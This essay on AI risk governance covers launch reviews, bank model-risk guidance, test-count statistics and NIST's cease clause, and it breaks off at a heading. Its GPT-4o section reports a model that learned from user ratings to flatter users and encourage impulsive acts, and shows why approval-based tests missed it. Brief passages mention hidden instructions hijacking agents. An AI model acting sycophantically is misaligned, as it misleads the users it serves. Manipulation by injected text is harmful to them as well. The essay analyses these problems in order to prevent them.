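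That model was a logistic regression, a standard method that is decades old. So the reply by Lin and colleagues is good evidence that statistics predict better than unaided intuition, but it does not contradict the finding that a very simple formula can match a complicated one. Their participants were also members of the public, and judges or probation officers might do better. For an organization that wants to predict how people will behave, a short formula is the obvious thing to try first, rather than the existing human process or an elaborate AI system.

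### Whether these results apply to the AI of 2026

Both studies used methods that are now old. To see what better AI could change, it helps to divide the error in a prediction into two parts, as Lundberg and colleagues do:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

Y is the outcome, X is the information available about a person, and f(X) is the prediction. The left side is the average squared error. The first term on the right is irreducible error, which arises because people with identical records have different outcomes. The second is learning error, the gap between the model's prediction and the true average outcome for people with that record. A better model can reduce learning error, but reducing irreducible error requires different information.

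Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out where the predictions had gone wrong. The best model had predicted a grade average of 3.15 for a boy they call Charles, who got 1.75. He was attending an online school and spent that term working in the basement, where he often played video games. The data available to the models ended when he was nine, so it could not have included this.

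Current AI models can get around the limit in one way, by using information that older methods could not easily handle, such as free text. In *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025), models used essays by people born in Britain in 1958 to predict their cognitive ability and education. The predictions were close to or better than those from genetic data or expert assessment. This improves on feeding survey answers into a regression, but it does not show that language models can predict evictions or layoffs, which depend more on sudden events. The results also may not hold for children today.

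The Fragile Families result applies even less to systems with other kinds of tasks. Wang and colleagues contrast social outcomes with physical and biological processes, which are more predictable. Most uses of general-purpose models, such as writing software or summarizing documents, do not involve predicting life outcomes, and no two-variable formula can do them. The non-AI alternative for these uses is usually a person, and the comparison depends on cost, speed and errors. The case for trying a simple formula first is therefore strong for a tool that predicts dropout from school records but weak for one that translates letters.

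### Making a fair comparison

The COMPAS studies show that the choice of task can easily determine the result. People matched the software when they had five facts and constant feedback, but did worse than it under more realistic conditions. An organization should therefore test every option, including its present process, on the same cases and with the information that staff actually have. It also needs to check that the task is worth doing. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes questions for a team to answer about whether the prediction itself is legitimate.

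All the options also need to be compared against the same baseline. COMPAS was 89% accurate for violent crime, the same accuracy as a rule predicting that nobody would be rearrested. Base rates also differ between outcomes in the Fragile Families data, where 23% of caregivers had job training but only 6% of families were evicted. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* (2025) points out that such differences make R² scores hard to compare across outcomes.

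The cost of an AI system should include everything the organization would not have to pay for without it. The ACLU gives the example of a system to detect fraud in public benefits. It might cost millions of dollars to build, millions more to audit, and still more to compensate people who wrongly lost their benefits, so paying some fraudulent claims could be cheaper.

Some of a system's harms do not appear in its budget. Kleinberg and colleagues proposed using predicted mortality to decide who should get a hip or knee replacement, and calculated that their method would avoid 10,512 futile operations. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 patients who would not have died, almost four for each operation avoided. Wang and colleagues object that judging whether this is acceptable requires asking patients, who differ in how much they value the surgery and how much risk they will take.

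Simple rules make it easier to involve the people affected. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, the US used broad categories such as age group and health care work instead of a personal risk score. Wang and colleagues argue that members of the public could debate these categories and work out roughly when their turn would come. The categories were still partly predictive, since age strongly predicts death from COVID-19.

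### A scoring model, a rule list or more caseworkers

Suppose a county wants to prevent evictions. Each year 10,000 households fall behind on their rent, and 1,000 of them would be evicted without help. The county spends $1 million a year on caseworkers, who negotiate with landlords and arrange grants. Each case costs $500, so they can help 2,000 households, which they take in order of application. The county now has another $300,000 a year and is considering three ways to spend it:

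- A scoring model would rank households by their risk of eviction. Development, audits and appeals would use up the whole $300,000.
- A short rule list would give priority to households that owe at least three months' rent or whose landlord has gone to court. This would cost $50,000 a year to design, test and run, leaving $250,000 for casework.
- More caseworkers would use all the money to help more households, still in order of application.

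The number of evictions prevented is A × r × e, where A is the number of households that would otherwise be evicted (1,000), r is the share of them the county reaches, and e is the share of those reached for whom help works, say 40%.

| Option | Households helped | Share of at-risk households reached (r) | Evictions prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the process alone | 2,000 | 20% | 80 |
| More caseworkers | 2,600 | 26% | 104 |
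| Scoring model | 2,000 | 45% | 180 |
| Rule list | 2,500 | 46% | 184 |

In this invented example, the model ranks households better, since the rules would reach only 40% of those at risk if the county could help just 2,000 households. The rules still prevent four more evictions because they leave enough money to help 500 more households. That difference is too small to decide the matter, so the county might choose the rules simply because tenants can understand them. But if several counties shared the model and its cost fell to $50,000 each, this county could use it to help 2,500 households. If the model then reached 52% of those at risk, it would prevent 208 evictions and clearly be the best choice.

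The assumption that help works equally well for everyone matters more. The households that the model and the rules put first may owe so much that a caseworker can rarely save their homes. If help worked for only 20% of them, using the model would prevent 90 evictions and using the rules 92, while hiring more caseworkers would still prevent 104. The county could test this assumption with a small trial before buying anything. It should also talk to tenants, who might point out that many landlords force people out without going to court, so those cases would be missing from court records and from any model trained on them.

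### Projects dropped before deployment

Some organizations have rejected an AI system before relying on it. The Life Years from Transplant score would have allocated donated kidneys partly according to how long each patient was likely to live after a transplant. Its AUROC was only 0.68, so it would have ranked about one in three pairs of patients in the wrong order. It would also have given patients a reason to neglect their kidneys, because those whose kidneys failed younger would have been more likely to get a transplant. According to Wang and colleagues, both problems contributed to the proposal's rejection.

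The credit-scoring company FICO found that complex machine learning models performed only slightly better than regression models, and kept the simpler regressions because people could interpret them. Amazon scrapped a hiring program that was inefficient and biased against women, a decision the ACLU cites as an example of responsible behavior.

These cases show that reasons for dropping a project can include poor accuracy, bad incentives, bias and too little improvement over a simpler method. There is no way to tell from them how common each reason is, because a company that quietly cancels a project has little to gain from telling anyone. Baumer and Silberman urged designers to publish abandoned designs and explain why they had not pursued them. Doing so would also help other organizations follow the Playbook's advice to catalog past failures.

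The ACLU recommended a "premortem", an exercise in which a team imagines that its system has failed and works out what could have caused the failure. It also wanted organizations to publish, in advance, the conditions under which they would stop a project.

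## Launch reviews and go/no-go decisions inside organizations

Companies commonly hold a launch review, in which people who did not build a system examine the evidence and someone with authority decides whether to release it. Companies use the review to bring objections and stopping conditions to the people who decide. NIST does not set out such a procedure, but two outcomes in its framework, Govern 2.3 and Measure 1.3, concern who should take part. More detailed examples come from technology companies and from banks, whose supervisors have published guidance on reviewing statistical models since the 1990s.

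### The steps of a launch review

A bank, for example, might want to release an AI agent, a system that can act as well as answer. The agent would reply to customers' questions and refund fees of up to $50.

The review begins once the team meets the entry criteria, which typically include a written purpose, a named owner, completed tests and a fixed version of the system. Without a fixed version, engineers may keep adjusting the agent after the tests, and the bank would then release a version it hadn't tested. An organization can also hold a first review much earlier. The second version of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook that the company has since rewritten, required teams to assess a system's impact while defining the product and to get approval before development started.

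Next, the team hands over an evidence file. For the refund agent, this would cover the test results, the agent's permissions, its known weaknesses, the plan for switching it off and the residual risks the team wants the bank to accept. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) sets a useful standard for such files: someone unfamiliar with a model should be able to learn from them how it works and what its assumptions and limits are. The software industry group BSA, in comments on NIST's first draft, also wanted organizations to record why they had judged a risk acceptable, so that a later reviewer can notice when the reason no longer holds.

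Reviewers who did not build the agent then look for faults in it and in the file. Under Measure 1.3, independent assessors, internal experts who were not front-line developers, or both "are involved in regular assessments and updates". This requirement is weak because an organization can involve reviewers and then ignore them. In the passage of NIST's first draft that BSA quoted, independent people had a role closer to the decision itself, since they would ideally evaluate whether a system's benefits outweighed its risks.

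A named person or committee makes the decision. Govern 2.3 makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about AI risks. Executives can delegate approval of routine launches, but they remain accountable for the results. BSA asked NIST to give executives an explicit role in go/no-go decisions on high-risk systems, but the final text does not include one.

The decision can be go, go with conditions, or no-go. In a conditional launch, the bank might release the refund agent to 1,000 customers for a month, with a $10 limit and an employee approving each refund. Each condition needs an end date and someone to check it, or the bank may forget it and end up with an unconditional launch.

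The product team and the reviewers should both be able to appeal a launch decision, for example if the team thinks the reviewers misread a test or the reviewers think the decision-maker ignored one. The appeal should go to someone senior to both sides, and it should have to cite new evidence or a specific error so that a determined team can't keep asking until someone agrees.

Approval should also expire. Microsoft's earlier standard called for another review of the impact assessment at least once a year, whenever a team added an intended use, and before each new release stage. For the refund agent, the bank might also require a review when the underlying model changes, the refund limit rises, or an incident costs a customer money.

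### Microsoft's review of sensitive uses

Microsoft organizes its AI governance around NIST's four functions, but adds a separate release step in which central teams check whether product teams have dealt with the risks. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes two levels of review. In the first, employees answer a few factual questions about a generative AI product, and a tool sends them the requirements for its level of risk. Nearly 2,500 cases went through this process between July 2025 and June 2026, or about ten every working day. At that volume, the questions need to sort products reliably, because a mistaken answer could give a risky product a light review.

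The second level is for "sensitive uses". A system qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- have serious consequences for a person's legal status or life opportunities, for example by setting priorities for access to health care
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict human rights, as cameras in public spaces could restrict the right to assemble

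These triggers depend on consequences and include misuse, so an app that identifies strangers from photographs would probably qualify even if it worked perfectly.

Companies escalate hard cases to more senior decision-makers. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a training page on an earlier version of the company's process, describes three facial recognition cases that went to a working group of experts. The group could refer a case to a company-wide committee that advised senior leadership, and senior leadership decided novel, high-impact cases. This is a sensible reading of Govern 2.3, since it reserves executives' time for cases without precedent.

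Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send email and manage calendars in Microsoft's office software, is a recent example of a launch with conditions. It qualified as a sensitive use because it can act for the user. The main risks reviewers identified included hidden instructions in documents or web pages that could hijack the agent. The team tested for these and made the agent ask for approval before sending or changing anything, unless the user had already given permission. Microsoft released it through an early-access program in late March 2026 and to customers generally in June.

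Some reviews have ended in refusal. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports that Microsoft declined to build and deploy certain applications, including real-time facial recognition for police in California. Microsoft's sensitive-uses team has processed more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, but that total is poor evidence of how strict the review is because it does not show how many submissions the team turned down or changed.

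### Bank rules from SR 11-7 to the OCC framework

The 2011 guidance from the Federal Reserve and OCC, known as SR 11-7, was more explicit about reviewers' powers than NIST is. It covered the quantitative models that banks use for tasks such as lending and valuing investments. Its main principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people. These reviewers needed an incentive to find faults, the competence to find them and enough influence to get the model changed.

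Validators were generally to have no responsibility for developing or using the model and no stake in the result. If they found significant deficiencies, the bank was to bar the model or allow it only under very tight constraints until it had fixed them. If the deficiencies were too severe to fix, the bank was to reject the model. Risk-control staff were to have authority to restrict a model's use, and any exception they granted was to be temporary.

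On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The new guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions. The OCC announced the change in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) and said the agencies planned to ask the public about banks' use of both kinds of AI. In November the OCC published its separate framework for examiners.

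| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (April 2026) | OCC framework (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Quantitative models in general | Complex quantitative models, excluding generative and agentic AI | Mainly generative and agentic AI |
| Main audience | Banks | Banks, especially those with over $30 billion in assets | OCC examiners |
| Review before first use | Expected, with extra controls if full validation was not feasible | Usual, but an urgent business need can justify earlier use | A bank may assess each use before deployment |
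| Later reviews | At least once a year, and after material changes | Frequency varies with the model | A bank may reassess after material changes |
| Force | Set supervisory expectations | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance alone | Sets no expectations for banks |

SR 26-2 keeps effective challenge, including the need for independence and influence. But the Federal Reserve now accepts that a bank may use a model before validating it when the business need is urgent, if the bank gives closer attention to the model's limitations and adds suitable controls. Under the new guidance, the quality of validation depends on its rigor rather than on the validators' place in the organization. This second change is smaller than it looks, because SR 11-7 already treated independence as a means to objectivity.

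The OCC framework suggests deciding which systems need the closest review by classifying them by their potential consequences, how much agency the bank has transferred to them and how closely people oversee them, rather than by their technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that a bank may document what a system should not do and when to suspend it, and may give people approval authority at "meaningful lifecycle gates".

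The word "may" matters because the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, as Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports. Banks will probably read it anyway to learn what examiners could ask. Flexible guidance is reasonable for technology that changes this quickly, and supervisors can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. But the flexibility weakens reviewers. Under SR 11-7, a validator could tell an impatient manager that the bank's supervisors expected independent review before launch. A validator reviewing the refund agent in 2026 has to rely on the bank's own policies for that authority.

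### How many clean tests are enough

A review often depends on a threshold, such as "the agent must make wrongful refunds in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations". The team runs tests, finds no failures and asks for approval. How much this proves depends on the number of tests.

If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of n tests in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

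(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes all n tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean tests, the bound is 1 in 100. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tests, or about 47,000 tests if there is a single failure. The bound means that a system with a higher failure rate would pass every test less than 5% of the time, not that there is a 95% chance the system is safe enough.

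Microsoft manually reviewed more than 2,000 pictures from its image generator MAI-Image-2 before release. If a particular kind of harmful picture never appeared among 2,000, that would rule out rates above roughly 1 in 670, and only for requests like those in the sample. Even at a lower rate, a popular service could produce many harmful pictures, which is one reason to combine manual review with automated tests, filters and monitoring.

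The 3/n rule assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose the agent passes all 30,000 of the bank's tests on ordinary questions, but 2% of real customers try to trick it, and they succeed once in 100 attempts. Even if the agent never fails with anyone else, its overall failure rate is 0.02 × 0.01, or 2 in 10,000, which is twice the limit. Another million tests on ordinary questions would not reveal these failures, because none of them would include an attempt to trick the agent.

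The tests also have to be independent. If an engineer writes 300 questions and a program rewords each one 100 times, the bank has 30,000 tests. But if all the versions of a question tend to pass or fail together, they provide little more evidence than 300 tests would, and the bound is about 1 in 100. Rerunning the same tests after fixing the failures can show that the fixes worked on those cases, but it gives a poor estimate of how often new ones will fail.

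A stricter threshold stops more bad systems but also more good ones. In the table, the good system fails once in 100,000 uses and the bad one 20 times in 100,000. A false no-go means rejecting the good system, and a false go means approving the bad one.

| Rule for approval | Chance of a false no-go | Chance of a false go |
|---|---|---|
| No failures in 10,000 tests | 10% | 14% |
| No failures in 30,000 tests | 26% | 0.2% |
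| At most 1 failure in 30,000 tests | 4% | 1.7% |
| At most 4 failures in 100,000 tests | 0.4% | Less than 0.01% |

With 30,000 tests, allowing one failure greatly reduces false no-gos but makes false gos about seven times as likely. The test also no longer meets the 95% standard, because a system with a failure rate exactly at the limit of 1 in 10,000 would pass 20% of the time. Reducing both errors requires more tests and a suitable allowance for failures. Running more tests while still allowing no failures makes it harder for a good system to pass.

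The right balance depends on what each error costs. If q is the chance that a system is unacceptable, L the loss from launching a bad system and D the loss from holding back a good one, launching makes sense on average only when:

q × L < (1 − q) × D

If a bad launch would do 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary delay, the organization should wait unless the probability of a bad launch is below about 5%. For a small update that engineers can reverse within minutes, the potential harm may be low enough to justify launching with much more doubt. A launch that looks favorable on average may still exceed the organization's risk tolerance.

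### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained the problem briefly that month in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and much more fully on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The programmer Simon Willison had called the first explanation "relatively thin". He welcomed the second in his own *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (Willison, 2025) and compared it to a good postmortem of a service outage.

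The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of users, and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI trained the model partly by reinforcement learning, in which developers score a model's responses and adjust it to make high-scoring ones more likely. The new version added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

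OpenAI already had a launch review with several kinds of evidence:

- Automated evaluations covered areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality.
- Internal experts spent time talking to the model, which the company informally called "vibe checks".
- Safety evaluations could block a launch, but mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide.
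- A/B tests gave the new version to a small number of users and measured their reactions, including their ratings and how they used it.

(For its most advanced models, the company also checked for severe dangers such as help with biological weapons.)

The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy.

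The company therefore had to decide whether a few people's unease outweighed good numbers. It launched because of the positive signals from users, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. OpenAI monitored the model over the next two days and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Most users therefore had the update for three to five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI, so a harmful response to even 1 in 10,000 would have affected 50,000 people.

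Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination (stating false information as fact), unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch. It committed to doing so on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said that it would:

- add sycophancy tests to the review
- give more weight to hands-on testing
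- sometimes let volunteers try a model before release
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

These changes address the right failure. The A/B test was especially misleading because it measured users' approval, which was close to what the new training signal had rewarded. A model that had learned to please people would do well on it, and a larger test would have made the same wrong result look more certain. The expert testers were useful because they drew on different evidence. Their doubts could justify a delay without being conclusive. If a bad launch would have been five times as harmful as a short delay, a one-in-six chance that they were right would have been enough reason to wait.

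OpenAI's account is less satisfactory about authority, because it says "we decided to launch" without identifying who decided or whether any tester could have appealed. The testers were experienced model designers, so they had the competence that bank supervisors wanted from validators. They were also involved, in the terms of Measure 1.3, but evidently didn't have enough influence. A promise to take their impressions seriously helps, but it would be stronger if it specified whose objection is enough to delay a launch.

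### Whether internal reviews yield to commercial pressure

Critics of internal review argue that a company cannot be trusted to judge its own launches. The company benefits from a launch immediately, while much of the harm comes later and falls on other people. Reviewers also depend on the company for their pay and promotion. On this view, reviewers will stop cheap or embarrassing projects but give in when a product matters to revenue.

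The Federal Reserve and OCC warned in 2011 that people who use a model are less likely to challenge results that favor them, and may think the model is low-risk simply because its results look good for the bank. They also warned that risk estimates can become too optimistic when business is going well. SR 26-2 makes some allowance for business pressure, since an urgent business need is now a reason to use a model before its validation is finished. Microsoft's reviewers face a similar problem in the nearly 30% of recent sensitive-use cases that involved custom systems for customers, where a refusal could lose the company a sale.

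This is good evidence that the incentive exists, but weaker evidence that reviewers usually give in to it. The GPT-4o launch fits the argument, because positive reactions from customers outweighed the testers' doubts. But OpenAI does not mention revenue or a competitor's deadline in its accounts, and it could have made the same mistake just by trusting numbers more than impressions. Reviewers can also have the opposite bias, because someone who is blamed for every bad launch and gets no credit for good ones has a reason to delay everything.

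One remedy is to give reviewers a veto. SR 11-7 came close to this by letting control staff restrict a model's use. A veto would have forced OpenAI to settle the testers' concerns before launching. It works only if the company cannot easily replace or overrule the person who holds it, and Govern 2.3 leaves responsibility with executives, who may want to do either. A reasonable compromise is to let executives overrule reviewers only if they give their reasons in writing. The Federal Reserve and OCC also suggested tying validators' pay to the quality of their reviews and having internal auditors check that validators have the right incentives to report problems.

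Outside audits reduce reviewers' dependence on an employer. Microsoft reports working over a year with ten firms on general AI testing and with eight firms and government institutes on severe risks, such as biological and cyber weapons. But outsiders take time to understand a system, and a firm that wants another contract may hesitate to recommend a no-go. Outsiders also need access before release if their findings are to inform a launch decision. The University of Michigan's study of the Epic sepsis model shows that outsiders can find problems, but it came too late for the hospitals already using the model.

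Companies can also publish their criteria in advance, so that others can see if they lower a standard. Each criterion also needs a test, and someone with the power to stop the launch if the system fails. OpenAI's public Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy before the April update, but no launch test measured it.

The Federal Reserve and OCC proposed judging whether reviewers have real influence by looking for cases in which a bank changed a model, or its use of one, because of their findings. AI companies could publish similar evidence, including how often reviews ended in refusal or conditions and how often executives overruled the reviewers. A low number of refusals would be hard to interpret, because teams may drop weak projects before review. Frequent overruling would be a much clearer warning that reviewers lack influence.

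## When risk is unacceptable and development or deployment should cease

Under the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, when an AI system "presents unacceptable negative risk levels", development and deployment should "cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed". NIST gives three examples: significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are actually occurring, or catastrophic risks are present. By describing these kinds of risk, NIST goes further than a launch review, which usually measures a system against standards that the company chose for itself.

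### What each phrase means

NIST does not specify who must find the risk unacceptable. It most likely means the organization itself, which sets its own risk tolerance. But the passage on tolerance also mentions the level of risk "acceptable to organizations or society", and a company could accept a risk that the people it would harm find unacceptable.

NIST's three examples of unacceptable risk differ in timing. Suppose a hospital uses a program to calculate drug doses. If an engineer discovers on Friday that Monday's update will double some children's doses, a significant impact is imminent. If children are already getting double doses and falling seriously ill, severe harm is occurring. A catastrophic risk can be present even if nothing has gone wrong and perhaps never will, as when a model could help someone make a biological weapon. NIST gives no minimum probability for catastrophic risks.

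The framework introduces its examples of unacceptable risk with "such as", so the list is illustrative. A significant harm that is already occurring can therefore justify a halt, even though the examples mention only "significant" impacts that are imminent and "severe" harms that are occurring. If the list were exhaustive, a harm that was significant but not severe would justify a halt the day before it began but not the day after.

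The clause uses "should," so it is a recommendation. It contains no exception for systems with large benefits, although an organization may already have considered the benefits when it judged whether the risk was acceptable.

The words "in a safe manner" matter because an abrupt stop can hurt people who depend on a system. The word "until" implies a temporary halt, but NIST sets no deadline, so the halt is permanent if nobody finds a way to manage the risk. NIST also doesn't say who decides when work can resume. A company that imposes its own halt can also lift it, and may be tempted to do so too early.

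### Stopping development as well as deployment

Ending deployment means people stop using the system, but ending development is harder to define. Suppose a developer is two months into training a general-purpose model when tests suggest that it could give real help to someone making a biological weapon. The developer has not released anything, so there is no public deployment to end.

The developer would first have to halt the training run. It would also have to stop other work that makes the model more capable, such as fine-tuning it or connecting it to new tools, because that work is also development. Training a successor by the same method would recreate the problem.

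The model still exists after training stops, and anyone who copies its weights has it too. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit, warned in its comments to NIST that the theft of higher-risk systems could be catastrophic. Stopping safely therefore includes protecting the weights, reducing the number of people who can access them, and tracing any copies that contractors or partners hold.

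Internal use would have to end as well. Employees may use an unreleased model to write software or run experiments, and NIST does not specify whether this counts as deployment. Treating it as neither development nor deployment would defeat the purpose of naming both. Keeping a model inside the company does not remove the danger that an employee might misuse it or that it might act harmfully on its own.

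A literal halt to all development, however, would stop the engineers who are trying to fix the problem, and the risk might then never become manageable. The hospital with the faulty dosing program should stop using it immediately but keep the engineers working on it. The sensible reading is that organizations should stop whatever creates or increases the risk and continue repairs and safety tests under tight controls. This exception also needs limits, because some safety tests make a model more dangerous to see what an attacker could do with it.

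### How the wording changed

NIST's concept paper of December 2021 contained a passage on catastrophic risks. The initial draft of March 2022 omitted it, as the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organization, pointed out in its comments. That draft also had no clause on ceasing development or deployment. NIST wrote instead that where a system presents unacceptable risks, the question is "whether an AI system should be designed, developed, or deployed at all".

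The cease clause appeared in the second draft that August, and NIST changed it again before publishing the final text.

| | March 2022 | August 2022 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Unacceptable risks" | "The highest risk" | "Unacceptable negative risk levels" |
| Examples | None | Negative impacts imminent, severe harms occurring, catastrophic risks present | The same three, but the impacts must be "significant" and "such as" comes first |
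| Response | Ask whether the system should exist at all | Cease safely, in "some cases" | Cease safely |
| When work may resume | Not stated | When risks can be "sufficiently mitigated" | When risks can be "sufficiently managed" |
| Section | Risk thresholds | Risk tolerance | Risk prioritization |

The change from "highest" to "unacceptable" matters most. "Highest" only ranks risks, so a company with ten harmless systems would still have one that ranks highest, while a company with ten dangerous systems could stop the worst and keep the other nine. The ACLU objected that it was unclear how anyone would decide which risks were highest. Deciding whether a risk is "unacceptable" doesn't require comparing systems with each other, but it does require a standard for what is acceptable.

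Dropping "some" also makes the clause firmer, since the August wording could mean that only some of the highest-risk systems had to stop. "Such as" extends the clause beyond the three examples, and "significant" excludes trivial impacts.

The change from "mitigated" to "managed", by contrast, loosens the wording. Mitigating a risk means reducing it, but under Manage 1.3 an organization can also respond to a risk by transferring or accepting it. A company might therefore argue that it had "managed" a danger by buying insurance, an argument the August wording would have ruled out completely. The argument is weak, because insurance covers the company's losses without making anyone safer, and a risk that remains unacceptable is by definition not one to accept.

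The final text replaces a question in the March draft with a recommendation, and it no longer covers design. It also allows work to restart if risk management improves, whereas the March draft treated better risk management as irrelevant once a risk was unacceptable.

### What commenters wanted

After the March draft, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked NIST for clear guidance on when to stop developing a system or refrain from deploying it. It also asked NIST to warn organizations against offsetting harms with benefits. The August draft partly met the first request. The warning would have been useful too, because offsetting lets a company cancel out a grave danger to some people with small conveniences for many others.

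The UC Berkeley researchers urged NIST to keep the August passage. They argued that people broadly agree on giving priority to the gravest risks, even though tolerances vary. They also cited a precedent in NIST's own information security guidance, SP 800-30, which includes a "catastrophic adverse effect" in its impact scale. The precedent supports asking organizations to look for catastrophic risks more than it supports telling them to stop, since a scale for rating impacts does not specify what to do about them.

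The ACLU complained that the draft made stopping look drastic. It argued that retiring a system can be routine in practice, for instance because the system costs too much or is slightly more harmful than a simpler tool. This criticism still applies to the final clause, whose examples are all grave. Someone reading that sentence alone might think that only an emergency justifies a halt.

Industry comments were fairly mild. Amazon Web Services criticized a passage on bias for its "alarmist tone", but its only proposal for the section containing the cease clause was an extra paragraph about low-risk uses. DeepMind's *DM feedback on the NIST AI RMF second draft* did not mention the clause. The trade group ITI, which represents large technology companies, came closer to opposing it, arguing that an absence of data should not justify halting all use or development of a technology. It asked NIST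 to clarify that a risk nobody can measure is not necessarily high. The final text includes such a statement and adds that the risk is not necessarily low either.

Other commenters may have opposed the clause, since NIST's *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* lists more than 70 individuals and organizations. After publication, at least one government body, the National AI Advisory Committee, quoted the clause in *Rights-Respecting AI* (NAIAC, 2023).

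### The circularity objection

The most serious criticism of the clause is that it is circular. The argument has five steps:

1. The clause applies only when a risk is unacceptable.
2. The AI RMF "does not prescribe risk tolerance".
3. Each organization therefore decides for itself which risks are unacceptable.
4. An organization that does not want to stop can set its tolerance above whatever risk its system presents.
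5. The clause therefore never stops anyone who would not have stopped anyway.

For example, a company whose system has a 1% chance per year of causing a major accident could declare a tolerance of 2% and carry on. The ACLU considered it unrealistic to expect a company that answers to shareholders to decide, under a voluntary framework, whether to give up the profit from a tool it has invested in.

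The third step is the weakest. NIST lets organizations set their own risk tolerance, but it does not define "unacceptable" as exceeding that tolerance, and its three examples of unacceptable risk can be applied without reference to it. If a dosing program is killing children, severe harm is occurring, whatever tolerance the hospital's risk policy sets. People can still argue about what counts as severe, but a company cannot change the word's ordinary meaning by revising its policy.

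Sector rules limit the third step further, because NIST leaves the choice of risk tolerance to organizations only where no such rules exist. A medical device maker, for example, cannot set whatever tolerance is convenient. Sector rules are much less help with general-purpose models, which belong to no single sector.

The fourth step assumes that an organization can change its tolerance whenever it likes without anyone noticing, which is harder if it has published its stopping conditions, as the ACLU proposes. If a hospital has announced that it will switch off an alert that misses more than one deteriorating patient in 5,000 patient-nights, and the alert then misses one in 500, patients and journalists can ask why it is still running. This works only if the hospital also publishes honest results and cannot quietly change the threshold. The Future of Life Institute's proposal that organizations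 document how they balance positive and negative risks would help, because a change of standard would then leave a record.

A risk tolerance can also restrain the organization that set it, because managers may find it awkward to abandon a limit they chose before the product existed.

The clause therefore has content, but the objection is correct that it cannot force a determined company to stop. The objection is strongest for the most capable general-purpose models, because few sector rules cover them, their developers have a lot of money at stake, and the example that fits them best, catastrophic risk, is the one for which NIST gives no probability.

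### Attempts to give "unacceptable" a fixed meaning

Setting thresholds is one way to escape the circle. The March draft defined these as values that establish "concrete decision points" and trigger a response. In a note on that draft, Chris McClean of Avanade gave the example of a company worried that its chatbot might anger customers. The company could count how many customers ask for a human each day and have a manager start a review when the number reaches 20. The same method could trigger a halt if the company can count something closely related to the harm. There is no daily count of near-misses for a biological attack, so a threshold for that risk would have to rely on tests of what a model can do.

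The Future of Life Institute wanted NIST to name some applications and methods as unacceptable, which would stigmatize them however well a developer claimed to manage the risk. It cited a German government commission that had sorted algorithms by risk and considered prohibiting some. The ACLU gave two examples: Minneapolis had banned facial recognition throughout its city government, and the European Commission had proposed a ban on social scoring, which the EU has since enacted. Lists like these are easy to apply and leave companies no discretion, but they go out of date. They also mostly cover uses, so they don't suit a model that is dangerous because of what it could do for anyone who obtained it.

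ITI said it did not want NIST to label whole sectors or uses as high-risk. It asked for criteria to help organizations assess the level of risk themselves, and complained that the second draft still lacked them. Criteria are more flexible than lists, but they only partly answer the circularity objection because the company still makes the decision.

Some state legislatures have attached legal benefits to following NIST's guidance. The original 2024 version of Colorado's AI law gave a defense to companies that found and corrected a violation and otherwise complied with the AI RMF or a comparable standard. Texas's 2025 law created a similar defense for a company that discovers a violation through internal review, if it substantially complies with a recognized framework such as NIST's generative AI profile, a companion to the AI RMF. Neither law mentions the cease clause, so a court might have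 to decide whether a company complied with the framework if it achieved the numbered outcomes but kept running a system that was causing severe harm. The company would have a hard time explaining that decision, which gives it some reason to take the clause seriously, but the defenses do not make the clause a legal duty to stop.

### A small chance of catastrophe

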